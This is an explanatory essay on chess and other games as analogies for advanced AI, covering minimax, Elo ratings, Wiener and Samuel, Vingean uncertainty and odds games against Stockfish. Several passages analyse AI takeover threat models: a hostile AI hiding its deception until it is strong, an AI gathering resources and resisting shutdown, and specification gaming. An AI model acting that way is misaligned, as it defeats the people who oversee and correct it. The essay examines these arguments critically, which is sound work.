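# Chess and other games as models of advanced AI development, and where the comparison fails

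## What a bounded game is, and how chess became a model for AI

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), people often use chess and other board games as a small model of AI development. Someone who expects a powerful AI system to get its way may point out that a chess program will predictably beat any human, even though no human can predict its moves. Someone who expects fast progress may cite how quickly programs passed the best players of chess and Go. Others point out that a chess player can try again after losing, while a failure with a dangerous AI system might leave nobody to try again. These arguments rely on different features of games, but it is easy to accept one and then assume the others.

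### The parts of a bounded game

The word "game" has no agreed definition. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists several and adopts a version of the game scholar Jesper Juul's, in which a game is a formal system with rules and a measurable outcome. Chess, checkers and Go belong to a narrower class called bounded games, which have fixed rules, a complete list of legal moves, a definite end and a result that the rules define.

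Six things specify such a game: the players, the set of states, the legal moves in each state, a rule that gives the next state for every state and legal move, the end states where play stops, and each player's payoff in each end state. A state is everything about the current position that matters for what comes next. In chess, this includes the placement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and which side may still castle. The payoffs in chess are one point for a win, half a point for a draw, and nothing for a loss. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) defines board games in nearly the same terms.

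Many arguments rely on two further features of chess. Both players see the whole state of the game at all times, which game theorists call perfect information. Poker lacks it because the other players' cards are hidden. Chess is also zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. A trade deal is not zero-sum, since both parties can come out ahead.

The six parts do not include the table under the board, the clock, the person who records the result, the computer that runs a chess program, or the opponent's freedom to leave. These belong to the game's setting, which the rules take for granted. Actions on the setting, such as bribing the arbiter, are not legal moves in chess.

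### Solving a game from its end

A complete specification makes it possible, in principle, to work out perfect play. In one game, for example, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last one wins.

A player can solve this game by working backward from the end. If no counters remain, the player to move has already lost, because the opponent took the last one. With one, two or three left, the player to move wins by taking them all. With four left, every move leaves the opponent one, two or three, so the player to move loses against correct play. With five left, the player to move wins by taking one and leaving the opponent four. In general, the player to move wins if at least one legal move leaves the opponent a losing pile, and loses if none does.

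| Counters left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses | wins | wins | wins | loses |
| Winning move | none | take 1 | take 2 | take 3 | none | take 1 | take 2 | take 3 | none |

A player who has to move from a multiple of four loses if the opponent plays correctly. From 21 counters, the first player can force a win by taking one, then answering one with three, two with two and three with one.

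The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the corresponding result for chess in 1913. Exactly one of three things is true: White can win whatever Black does, Black can win whatever White does, or each side can guarantee at least a draw. Nobody knows which, though most strong players would guess the draw. The theorem requires most of the features above: perfect information, no dice, a finite number of positions and two opposed sides.

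This calculation is infeasible for chess. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) assumes that a typical master game lasts 84 single moves, with about 38 legal choices at each. That gives 38^84 lines of play, a number with more than 130 digits. If each of the 10^75 atoms in the universe, by his count, had examined a million positions a second since the Big Bang, together they would have examined about 10^99. Many lines reach the same positions, so the true task is smaller, but it is still far out of reach. Checkers has only about 5 × 10^20 positions, but Epstein recounts that Jonathan Schaeffer's team still needed 16 years to prove that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

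### Engines, search and self-play

Programs that play well therefore use a method that takes less computation than solving the game. The American mathematician Claude Shannon described it in 1950, in what Ensmenger identifies as the first published article on programming a computer to play chess. The program builds a tree of possible continuations a few moves deep. It has no results to work back from at the tips of the tree, so it estimates the value of each position there with a formula called an evaluation function. For example, the formula might count a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and add points for well-placed pieces. The program then works backwards from these scores, as in the counter game.

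Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black can choose between replies that lead to scores of +5 and −3 for White; after the second, between +1 and 0. White would like the +5, but Black will pick the −3, so the first move is worth −3. The second is worth 0, so White plays it. This procedure, called minimax, works back level by level to the present position, taking the highest score when it is White's turn and the lowest when it is Black's. A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the answer. For example, once White has found a move worth 0, the search can drop another move as soon as one reply to it scores −3, without examining the other replies. Minimax can still miss a disaster one move beyond the point where the search stops, which programmers call the horizon effect.

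An engine is a program that plays a game. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are the best-known chess engines today.

Shannon expected the brute-force version to be slow and weak, and preferred a selective search that would follow only promising lines, as a human master does. The brute-force version still proved more successful, mainly because it got better whenever computers got faster.

A program can learn its evaluation function from experience instead of getting it from a human expert. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, began a checkers program in 1949 whose scoring formula changed with experience, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, counts it among the first successful self-learning programs. Samuel chose the formula's features, such as how freely the pieces could move, and the program adjusted the weight on each feature after games against people or against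 itself. Learning from many games against copies of itself is called self-play, and it gives a program an opponent that is always available and improves at the same rate. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from self-play alone in less than a day. The method depends heavily on the game being bounded, because the computer must be able to generate legal positions with little computation, determine the winner without human judgment, and lose a million times without consequences.

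### Measuring strength

Chess also came with a ruler. The Elo rating, named after the Hungarian-born physicist Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength from which anyone can calculate how two players should fare against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player who leads by 100 points has an expected score of 0.64, rising to 0.76 at 200 points, 0.91 at 400 and 0.99 at 800. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores.

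The expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is not the same as the chance of winning. An expected score of 0.76 over 100 games is consistent with 76 wins and 24 losses, or with 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses.

The formula also assumes that all players can be placed on a single line from weak to strong. A lead of 400 points means that the stronger player scores ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and two such leads multiply to a hundred to one. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can describe them. Ratings are also meaningful only among players of the same game who are linked by results, so a chess rating of 3,600 can't be used to predict performance at anything except chess.

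An article in Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, proposed computer chess as a general measure of how far AI still was from its goals. This was appealing because, as Ensmenger observes, chess programmers could report steady progress on a scale the public already understood, while researchers working on language or reasoning had no comparable number.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Norbert Wiener made the first serious argument that used a game program to illustrate the dangers of AI. He published it in *Science* on 6 May 1960, long before any engine could challenge a chess master. Wiener was the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

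In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, IBM's learning machines played checkers markedly better than the person who had programmed them, though they were still clumsy in the endgame. He thought this refuted the comfortable belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in.

One concern was that people may well be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has acted. In that case an off switch is not enough, because the operator also needs to know in time when to use it.

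Wiener's other point was about goals, and he illustrated it with nuclear war rather than checkers. If a government wanted a learning machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, the machine could not learn from real wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from a war game, which has rules for who wins. If those rules differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". His more ordinary example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. AI researchers now call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal measure of success in a way the designer did not intend.

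Wiener took a single fact from checkers, that a learning program can outplay its programmer. He did not claim that the world is a big game of checkers. He wrote that war and business have no complete theory, and he doubted that perfect play was the right ideal outside trivial games. In his example, Admiral Nelson won by judging correctly how inexperienced his opponents were, and would have done worse had he assumed the best possible enemy. The danger in Wiener's war example comes from the ways war differs from a game.

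Samuel, the programmer in question, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. His program had lost to him at first and later beaten him, according to the annotated edition of his *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, but he disagreed with Wiener's interpretation of this. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them under rules the programmer wrote.

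Samuel and Wiener disagreed less than their tone suggests. Samuel was right that his program did not acquire a wish to win, because he had written that goal into it. But Wiener's war machine has no will of its own either. Its fault lies in the purpose people gave it. Wiener thought nobody could check in advance what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", and knowing that every consequence follows from the instructions does not help someone who cannot work out the consequences.

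Samuel could have made a better objection, that outplaying one's maker at checkers was a low bar. *Learning to Play* puts the program at amateur level as late as about 1970. Its most famous success was a 1962 win over Robert Nealey, a strong player. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, an analysis that draws on Schaeffer's far stronger checkers program, finds that Nealey threw away a drawn position with one move. The program later threw away its advantage with a move that earlier commentators had praised as masterly, but Nealey missed his chance. Even so, Wiener's inference needs only that a program can surpass its programmer at something, and later engines have clearly done so.

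Samuel did not change his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier essay by Wiener. He called the later fears "largely unjustified" and the preoccupation with them almost paranoid. He also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he believed computers would always be severely limited.

### The fruit fly of AI

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending a physics institute's expensive computer time on a chess program by calling chess the *Drosophila* of AI. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly that Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students used to work out much of the basis of genetics. The flies are cheap and breed fast, and what holds for their chromosomes also holds for those of other animals. Kronrod claimed that chess could play the same role in the study of thought.

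There were good reasons to use chess as a model for AI. Shannon had recommended it because its moves and goal are sharply defined and it is "neither so simple as to be trivial nor too difficult for satisfactory solution". Defenders of the comparison could also argue that useful results might take decades. One defender, quoted on the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page, noted that fly-breeding during the First World War had commercial uses only decades later, in genetic engineering.

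John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and worked on computer chess himself, liked the comparison but was dismayed by what his colleagues did with it. In a draft paper dedicated to Kronrod's memory, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming had become a sport and a business. A machine had just beaten a grandmaster, but it used millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did. Eight years later, after IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, McCarthy (1997) made the point more sharply in *AI as Sport*. If geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, he wrote, "we would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He did think computer chess had produced some science. For instance, he credited Barbara Liskov with showing that, for certain endgames, chess books teach a way to tell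 whether one position improves on another rather than a sequence of moves.

Ensmenger explains why computer chess researchers came to compete on playing strength. Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and anyone could improve one component without touching the rest. Each new generation of hardware made it stronger. Tournaments rewarded strength, and there was a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a world champion. By the end of the 1960s, nearly everyone had dropped the alternatives to minimax. Researchers had chosen chess over Go and checkers partly for reasons unrelated to its rules. Western researchers played it and thought it prestigious, and it came with a notation, a library of recorded games and a rating system. Ensmenger judged that the field produced much stronger programs but little new theory, and he wrote that computer chess never found a second use as fruit-fly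 research did in population genetics.

That last verdict has held up poorly. When Ensmenger wrote, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, but in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top-ranked professional using neural networks and self-play. AlphaZero then brought similar methods to chess, which Kasparov took as a sign that the game could still serve as a laboratory of cognition. McCarthy's complaint is more accurate as a description of the decades before these programs.

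### Superhuman play without general ability

Almost nobody correctly predicted what would follow from a machine that could beat the world champion. Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, wrote with William Chase in 1973 that the builders of a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Shannon had been more careful, saying that such a machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

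After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people narrowed their definition of intelligence. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on 480 specially designed chips. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 terms, and its opening book drew on 700,000 grandmaster games. It could only play chess, and IBM took it apart after the match. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded that one can play chess without deep thought, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

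Experts misjudged both what computer mastery of chess would bring and when it would happen, and their forecasts of the date erred in both directions. In the late 1950s, Simon predicted a computer champion within ten years and was off by three decades. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted to the opposite error. After Kasparov won the first match in 1996, McDermott told his students at Yale that computers would need many more years, but they needed only one.

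Schaul and colleagues recall the old expectation that progress on a game as complex as chess would yield techniques useful for real problems. Their own assessment is "well, no". That seems fair for minimax with specialised chips. It is too harsh on learning, and they also credit Samuel's checkers program with starting a major strand of modern AI research. The methods proved useful elsewhere, even though the finished programs could not be applied beyond their own games. Epstein illustrates how narrow a program's skill can be. A person who has grasped the fork in tic-tac-toe, a move that makes two threats at once, will more easily spot a fork in chess. Deep Blue may have had a term for forks among the 8,000 in its evaluation function, but it could not use the idea in another game.

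Chess strength is therefore poor evidence of general ability, and few people who compare AI with chess today rely on it for that. They rely on narrower properties of games, most commonly that the more skilled player tends to win, even when nobody can say how. People who use this property usually also assume, without noticing, that both sides start with equal resources. In chess each side begins with sixteen pieces, and a player who starts without a queen needs much more skill to win. People arguing about sudden progress point to how quickly programs learned to play, while those arguing about safety testing point to replay, since a lost game does no harm and another can begin at once.

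Chess also has fixed rules that everyone knows, so a program can practice in an exact copy of the game. A chess engine can only move pieces and cannot act on its surroundings, which is why the computer scientist Steve Omohundro caused a stir by imagining a chess robot that resists being switched off. Finally, chess has two sides with exactly opposed interests. People adopt this assumption, often without saying so, whenever they describe the future as a match between humanity and AI or as a race between two countries.

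## Predicting who wins without predicting the moves

An ordinary club player will lose to Stockfish. Anyone who knows chess can predict this without being able to predict which moves Stockfish will make. This fact about chess comes up more often than any other in arguments about AI risk. People conclude from it that a far more capable AI system would win a conflict with humanity, and that being unable to describe how it would win is no objection.

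### Kasparov and Mr. G

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked out the idea in two blog posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov plays better than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". In any position, an amateur would predict the same move for either man, the one that looks best to an amateur. A game can still test the amateur's belief that Kasparov is better. The amateur expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that are wins for Kasparov, and a draw or a loss would be evidence against the belief.

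Yudkowsky compares this to getting a lift to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict the turns but can predict the arrival, given that the driver wants to get there, plans competently and knows the streets. The prediction about Kasparov likewise depends on knowing what he is trying to do, which is obvious in a game of chess.

Some readers were unimpressed. One pointed out that a pinball's path is also hard to calculate, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and this doesn't make gravity intelligent. Another compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature will be about 20°C.

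The thermostat is a better comparison than the pinball, because its actions depend on the result it is set to produce. A pinball falls, and would land in a different hole if someone moved the obstacles. But the thermostat's setting predicts the room's temperature only if the heater is powerful enough. On a cold enough night, a small heater running constantly will not keep the room at 20°C, however well the thermostat works.

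### Why a surprising move is bad news

The other post, *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), adds that a strong opponent's surprising move should make an amateur more confident of losing. A commenter objected that a player who moves at random also makes surprising moves, and those should make the amateur more confident of winning.

A person can be unsure of a chess program's next move and still expect it to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an amateur writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The amateur therefore has the same expectations about the next move from either program, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance of beating RandomBlue.

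Suppose the amateur assigns a total probability of 5% on each turn to moves that are in fact blunders. RandomBlue will then blunder about once in twenty moves, and its chance of getting through a 40-move game without a blunder is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Deep Blue will blunder far less often, because the 5% reflected the amateur's ignorance of which moves were bad. If Deep Blue plays a move that the amateur thought unlikely, the move is probably better than it looked. The amateur learns nothing about the move's quality if RandomBlue plays it, because RandomBlue picks its moves at random.

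Such a lottery can produce dreadful moves, because an amateur gives some probability to moves that lose for reasons only a master would see. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post doubted this, arguing that a sensible observer would give dreadful moves no chance, but that holds only for moves the observer can recognise as dreadful.

*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument with Stockfish 17. It explains that although the rules of chess settle everything, people can still be uncertain about a game because those rules have far more consequences than anybody can work out. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, the weaker one learns something new about those consequences.

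Vingean uncertainty is the combination of less confidence about a capable agent's actions and more confidence about their outcome. Arbital named it after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In chess, the reasoning is that anyone who could work out exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue. (Someone with a copy of the program could run it to get the moves, but they would be relying on the program's skill.)

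Grandmaster Andrew Tang's match against an early version of Leela Chess Zero shows that the winner can be predictable even when the moves are not. In Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, Tang recalls that he didn't like his chances before the match. He was right, scoring one win and six draws in 44 games. But he had not foreseen a knight sacrifice on f2, which he called a move you don't expect from an engine. His score of 4 out of 44 corresponds to a rating gap of almost exactly 400 points, large enough to safely predict the result of the match but not of every game.

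Observers can also misjudge how strong the stronger player is. After AlphaGo's second win over a top professional, Yudkowsky (2016) suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that a game against a truly superhuman player might look evenly matched to human experts until the machine won. AlphaGo then lost the fourth game, and he added a note that the loss at least partly invalidated the point. A prediction that the stronger side will win is only as reliable as the evidence that it is stronger. Some Go programs with superhuman results have since lost to much weaker opponents who found a flaw in their play.

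### From chess to AI systems

The argument entered the research literature as a reply to the claim that superintelligent AI would be inherently unpredictable, so nobody could say anything useful about it. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a workshop paper for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) argue that as a system becomes more capable, its particular plans become harder to predict but some properties of the outcome become easier to predict. Their example is a chess program with enormous computing power.

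A chess player's goal is public, while an AI system's goal may be unknown or may differ from what its designers intended. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore predict broad classes of behaviour that would help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation and collecting resources. In their mathematical model, the world consists of separate regions, and the agent chooses the best of all feasible strategies. Extra resources can only widen its choices, so it takes them wherever doing so causes no lasting loss, unless its goal gives it a specific reason to refrain. This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, which include perfect planning. Centuries of play show that skill leads to wins in chess, but the model assumes a similar link for AI systems in the world at large without providing evidence for it.

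Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that going into the details was pointless. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal quotes him as saying that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

Miles has a fair point about the burden of proof. If someone says Stockfish can't beat them because they have prepared a good opening, Stockfish's record is enough reason to doubt them, and nobody needs to refute the opening move by move. Similarly, a critic who finds a flaw in one imagined AI takeover plan has not shown that a more capable planner would fail. But the details of a conflict also include what each side starts with and what it can do, and we can't learn those in advance from a record of results.

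### Working the numbers

Titotal, a blogger who estimates his chess strength at about 1100 on the international scale, used the Elo formula to calculate his expected score against much stronger players. Against a master rated 2200, it is 1 / (1 + 10^(1100/400)), or about 1 in 560.

| Opponent | Rating | Lead over 1100 | Expected score of the 1100 player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess master | 2200 | 1100 | about 1 in 560 |
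| Magnus Carlsen | 2853 | 1753 | about 1 in 24,000 |
| Stockfish 14 | 3549 | 2449 | about 1 in 1.3 million |

Titotal describes these as chances of victory, but an expected score of 1 in 560 could also come from one draw in every 280 games and no wins.

The figures are much less precise than they look. Nobody has checked the last one, and playing 1.3 million games at ten a day would take more than 350 years. A gap of 2,449 points applies the formula's factor of ten about six times, so any error in that factor compounds. If the true factor were eight, the expected score would be about 1 in 340,000, and if it were twelve, about 1 in 4 million. Engines also earn their ratings mainly against other engines, so their ratings are hard to compare with those of human players.

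When the skill gap is this large, the rare upset probably has little to do with chess. Titotal thinks that his real chances against Carlsen depend on whether Carlsen is drunk, and that to beat Stockfish he would have to stumble on a bug in the program.

Whether the amateur would score one point in 340,000 games or one in 4 million, the amateur would in practice lose every game. But the prediction is nearly certain only because the gap in skill is so large, and a small lead guarantees very little. No rating system covers conflicts between humans and AI systems, so nobody can look up how large the gap would be.

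### The argument as premises

Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. One side is much more skilled at this particular contest.
2. The contest keeps rewarding extra skill at the levels the two sides have reached.
3. The sides start with roughly equal resources.
4. The contest takes place.

If all four hold, the more skilled side will probably win, even though the other side can't foresee how.

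These assumptions plainly hold in an ordinary game of chess between an amateur and Stockfish, but outside chess each needs its own support. Equal resources matter a great deal even in chess, since titotal beat Stockfish in nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen. Two sides may never compete if their aims don't conflict or if they do better by trading.

One side may also not notice that the contest has begun. Titotal imagines people discovering a hostile AI system early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers. A commenter replied that discovering deceit is itself a battle of wits, and that a malevolent system would not reveal itself at its weakest. This is reasonable, but it depends on the system already being better at hiding than people are at looking. That needs separate evidence, because a general claim that the system is smarter doesn't establish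 that it is skilled at deception.

### Ceilings on skill

Some games stop rewarding skill beyond a certain point, though people tend to assume from chess that a contest will keep rewarding it. In tic-tac-toe, a child who has learned a few replies to the opening move and always blocks two in a row can draw against any opponent. *What is Vinge's principle?* describes this as a ceiling on how good anyone can be at the game. A superintelligent computer could not find a winning strategy, because none exists. The counter game has a ceiling too, and a weaker player who knows the trick and moves first from 21 counters can win.

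Chess allows a much wider range of skill than tic-tac-toe. Six steps of 400 rating points separate a player rated 1100 from Stockfish 14, so one could imagine a line of seven players in which each scores ten points for every one scored by the player below. Such a line would be impossible in tic-tac-toe because the players would soon all be drawing with each other.

Chess has a ceiling as well, though a much higher one. The best engines draw with each other very often, and some people suspect that they could hold a draw against a perfect player. If so, a program far more skilled than Stockfish would almost never beat it, though both would still easily beat amateurs. The premise therefore holds only if the weaker side is well below the ceiling, however strong its opponent is.

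### Is a real conflict more like chess or tic-tac-toe?

Yudkowsky and others who work on AI alignment think that people fall far short of the best possible performance in the real world. *Rich domain*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, calls a domain rich if people can't search through all its best strategies and can't easily set firm limits on what is achievable in it. It ranks several domains by increasing richness, starting with tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as purely logical games. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go because a real game has a human opponent and takes place in a room. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a physical game of chess that are not moves, including annoying the opponent, bribing the referee and switching pieces while nobody is looking.

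Another argument starts from how badly people make real-world decisions. We often see afterwards that a government or a company missed an obvious option, which suggests that people are closer to a small child who keeps forgetting the rules than to a grandmaster. Small differences in skill between people also seem to produce large differences in results. One defender of this view noted that China's government had far more money than OpenAI but could not match its language models. A critic answered that China had not put all that money into language models, so the example did not show skill beating resources.

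*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* counters that humans can partly predict how a superintelligent system would act, citing AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and researchers found many human concepts inside its neural network. Experts could follow most of its moves. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. The essay predicts that a superintelligent system asked to design a fusion power plant would run imperfect simulations and do experiments, as human engineers do, because the same physics would constrain it.

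Commenters replied that chess allows too narrow a range of strategies to settle the question. They thought the answer was different for Go, which has a larger space of strategies. Someone who went from tic-tac-toe to chess and then to Go would see skill matter more at each step, and might expect it to matter even more outside games.

Experts could make sense of AlphaZero's moves, but its familiar style doesn't help its opponents much. The essay predicts that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters together won one. The evidence weakens the claim that a superior player's moves must be incomprehensible, but gives almost no reason to doubt that the superior player wins.

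A conflict consists of many separate tasks, so it also seems a mistake to ask whether "the real world" as a whole has a ceiling on skill. Some tasks have a low ceiling. If two people encrypt a message with a truly random key as long as the message, keep the key secret and use it only once, no amount of intelligence will recover the text from the encrypted version. Persuading the person who holds the key leaves much more room for skill. Forecasting the weather a year ahead leaves little room for skill because weather is chaotic.

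The less skilled side should therefore try to move the contest to tasks where extra skill soon stops helping. One plan described on Arbital is to restrict a question-answering AI so severely that it has almost no strategies to choose from but, as Arbital acknowledges, people have to know that the restriction has worked. The more skilled side, meanwhile, will look for tasks where its skill counts. On balance, this supports comparing real conflict to chess, but it does not justify the near-certainty about who will win that we have in a game against Stockfish.

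### Stockfish is not perfect either

A player can dominate without playing near-perfectly. Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, a computer he called about as intelligent as an alarm clock. Looking back on the loss, he told Fortune (2018) that a computer "doesn't have to be perfect, it has to be better", meaning that it has to make fewer mistakes than its human opponent.

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes the same point about a much stronger program. The post puts Stockfish's rating at 3700, more than 800 points above the human record, then shows a position it badly misjudges. White has extra pieces but cannot break through Black's defence, known as a fortress, and Black can move the king back and forth forever. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close to the fifty-move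 rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero does no better.

Commenters disagreed about what this proves. One said that fortresses are rare and that a slightly weaker version of Stockfish could probably handle them. The developers test every change by having versions of the program play each other, and detecting fortresses had not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The post's author replied that the flaw is more basic, because Stockfish evaluates positions piecemeal, and people can solve some composed puzzles hundreds of moves long that computers can't. One commenter suggested changing the title to "Dominant doesn't mean perfect", but another thought that also missed the point.

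That phrase still describes the evidence well. The post concludes that an AI system could have gaps that any person would notice and still win a struggle for control of the future. This is a sound reply to people who are reassured by an AI system's silly mistakes. However, a fortress is also a small region of chess where the limit on useful skill is as low as in tic-tac-toe, so a weaker player who reaches one will draw with anybody. Reaching one is hard because the stronger player has the whole game to prevent it, and fortresses are too rare to save many amateurs.

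### Narrow skill and general intelligence

All of these examples use programs that can only play games. In 2025, this led commenters to discuss whether Stockfish was any guide to a far smarter system. They were responding to a post by Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, about how hard it is to reason about the ways such a system could evade his plans.

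One commenter said that it was not, because narrow intelligence differs in kind from general intelligence. In this commenter's view, a superintelligence would not be a collection of separate engines for chess, cooking and navigation. Stockfish's results could at most set a lower bound on what it could do, since a general system might win by stepping outside the game. Another participant agreed that people need to specify the game, but thought that a sufficiently lopsided game would stay lopsided however much anyone spent on training the engine. On that view, the practical task is to keep the real contest unbalanced in humanity's favour.

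The objection that chess engines have only a narrow skill is correct, but a skill gap still lets us predict the winner. The prediction requires only that one side be better at the contest in question. Kasparov was more capable than Deep Blue at nearly everything, but he lost because the contest was chess. For the same reason, Stockfish's results are no evidence that an AI system will surpass people at deception, strategy or war. Anyone who applies the chess argument to those contests has to show first that the AI system is better at them.

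## How large a handicap offsets greater skill

The prediction that the more skilled side wins assumes that both sides start with similar resources. Strong chess players have long given odds to much weaker opponents, which means the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. At queen odds, for example, the stronger player has no queen. By varying the missing piece, people can measure how much extra material makes up for a given gap in skill.

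### An amateur with an extra queen

As a child, titotal played chess against his father, a strong tournament player, who started without his queen because titotal otherwise had no chance of winning. As an adult rated about 1100, he played Stockfish 14 with pieces removed from its side. He used Lichess, a free chess website, and chose the strongest computer opponent available, which takes one second per move.

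He won nine of ten games at queen odds, and lost the other by blundering his own queen. His method was to leave nothing unprotected and to exchange pieces whenever he could. On the usual piece values, he started with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the totals fall to 27 and 18, and he has 50% more. The lead is still nine points, but it matters more when fewer pieces remain, and Stockfish has fewer left to set traps with.

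Smaller handicaps were much harder for him. When Stockfish played without its bishops, he won two of the four games he describes. When it played without a rook, he lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and he needed another 30 or so to win. When it played without a knight, he lost every game.

The result at rook odds is surprising, because a rook is usually counted as worth only one point less than two bishops. Titotal attributes it to the rook being shut in its corner during the opening. He was in effect playing Stockfish with equal pieces until he could bring his extra rook into play, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of his advantage.

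He also worked out what rating he would have needed to score as well against Stockfish with equal pieces. Rearranged, the Elo formula gives

own rating = opponent's rating + 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

where p is the expected score. For a score of 2% the last term is −676, which takes Stockfish's 3549 down to about 2870. Titotal gives 2750, but a player with that rating would score only 1%. The same formula also gives the rating that Stockfish's results against an 1100 player would earn it.

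| Missing from Stockfish's side | Titotal's score | Rating he would need with equal pieces | Rating Stockfish's results would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 2% | about 2870 | about 1780 |
| Two bishops | about 50% | about 3550 | about 1100 |
| Queen | about 90% | about 3930 | about 720 |

These figures are rough. Nine wins in ten games is consistent with a true winning rate of anything from about 55% to nearly 100%.

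A handicap is also worth different amounts to different players. Titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, who puts a knight at around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is near international master level (a rating of about 2400). When Kaufman gave knight odds to his own students, he broke even against those rated about 1800, so the knight was worth only 600 points. He thinks it is worth perhaps 50 points among average eight-year-olds, because they lose pieces by accident so often that starting with an extra one hardly matters. This is why titotal's father could beat a child without his queen, while Stockfish could not beat the adult.

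In a reply to Robert Miles's chess comparison, Titotal concluded that a large enough imbalance of resources will always be too much to overcome, however intelligent the side with less. He thought people might have far more resources than a hostile AI system if they discovered it early. A less intelligent AI system that cooperates with people might also defeat a more intelligent one that doesn't. He added that we can learn very little from a few games of chess about how large the advantage would need to be.

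### Was Stockfish a fair test?

Critics of the experiment objected to Stockfish as an opponent for two reasons. Its developers had never trained it to play without a queen from the start, so titotal may have measured how badly it copes with unfamiliar positions. It also looks for the best move against perfect replies, but a player who is a queen down will lose to perfect replies and needs the opponent to make mistakes.

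Suppose an engine in a lost position has two moves. A quiet move gives it a 2% chance of escaping. The other move sets a trap, which gives the engine a 1% chance if the opponent sees it and a 60% chance if the opponent falls into it. Against someone who falls into such traps one time in five, the trap gives the engine a 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8% chance. Minimax still picks the quiet move because it assumes the opponent always finds the best reply.

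If the critics were right, a program built for odds games would do far better than Stockfish. Volunteers from the Leela Chess Zero project built several.

### How Leela's odds versions work

The volunteers began with ordinary Leela networks and a setting called contempt, which makes the program expect weaker moves from its opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that play got worse as they removed more material. Missing bishops caused particular trouble because the network "seemed to hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence left. So the objection about unfamiliar positions was right, at least for Leela.

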